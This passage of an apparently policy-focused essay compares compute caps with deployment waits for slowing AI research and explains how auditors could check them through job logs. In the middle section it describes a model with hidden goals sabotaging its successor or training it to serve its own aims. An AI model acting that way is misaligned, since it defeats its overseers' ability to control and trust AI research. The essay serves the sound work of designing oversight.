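Anthropic's 14 days could still provide useful evidence if the company opens ordinary use in stages. In the earlier example, 50 staff ran 1,000 sessions a day, which comes to 14,000 over two weeks. If a given failure never appeared in those sessions, the company could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 4,700. But the sessions would include no capabilities research, which is the work the company is about to allow. Safety researchers could partly make up for this by running research tasks in isolation and discarding the results.

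### Waits compared with compute caps

Another way to slow AI development is to limit the computing power that companies spend on it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking internal deployment instead, mostly as part of a system in which a risk assessment decides what a company may do. Two members of the AI Futures Project replied in late November. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish three policies:

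- a **compute cap** limits the percentage of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research;
- a **deployment lag** requires a company to do AI research with models of a certain age, or with models no more capable than those it had at that time;
- a **freeze** sets a level of ability above which companies may not use a model for AI research.

The 14-day and 60-to-90-day waits are short deployment lags. elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Ideally they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-term benefits. They think the choice is close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

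The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the same group. In an illustration from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to about 20% of its computing and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid self-improvement) by a year. That is several times the effect Lifland estimates for a 60-to-90-day wait, though the milestones are not identical.

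#### Does labour or computing limit research?

The comparison depends partly on what holds research back. METR credited AI assistance with about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is under 50%. Researchers who work faster need more computers to test their ideas, so the company had a strong reason to add computing at the same time. Tadepalli concludes that this favours limits on research computing, and uses an equation in which progress depends on both:

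**Progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45**

If a new model makes all labour, human and AI, 1.5 times as productive and the amount of computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5^0.55, or about 1.25. A 60-day wait then delays progress by 12 days per generation instead of 20, because faster researchers would have spent more of their time waiting for experiments.

Cutting research computing from 64% of the total to 15% would reduce progress to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of its previous rate, even if labour did not change. Labour would probably fall too, since the agents that do research also need computing. The equation therefore supports the view that a cap would slow progress sooner and by more.

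The dispute remains unsettled because a cap on research computing does not stop an untested model from doing the research that remains. A model with hidden goals can sabotage its successor while using 15% of the company's computers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that limiting which models a company may use for research also delays when AI could sabotage that research or train the next model to serve its own aims. Hubinger's approach is more relevant to a company deciding whether to trust a new model, while a cap looks stronger on current estimates for a government that mainly wants more time.

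#### How an auditor would check

To verify a cap, an auditor has to know how much computing the company uses and what it is used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the longer version of the proposal, proposes that the company log every job that runs on its computers, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI models and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

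Dean and Larsen's main worries include a company using computers outside the logging system and labelling capabilities research as something else. They don't think the basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

The same logs would help to enforce a wait, because they would record which model handled each internal request and which research jobs it launched. An auditor could search them for capabilities experiments started by a model still in its waiting period. It would be much harder to catch an engineer who asked the new model for an idea and then ran the experiment without it. A few such cases would have little effect under a cap, since the experiments would still count towards the limit, but one good idea could give the company much of the benefit that a wait was supposed to postpone.

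annawang's rule would be easier to audit than Anthropic's, because nobody has to judge the purpose of each task. If the checkpoint runs anywhere outside the approved test environment before its date, the company has broken the rule. The drawback is that the company cannot use its best model to find security flaws during the wait, which Anthropic's rule allows.

Dean and Larsen also recommend that companies publish descriptions of about 30 projects classed as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they use. Anthropic could try this during its 14-day wait without any new law. METR's team inside the company could draw a random sample of the new model's work from those two weeks and report how much of it would help build the next model.
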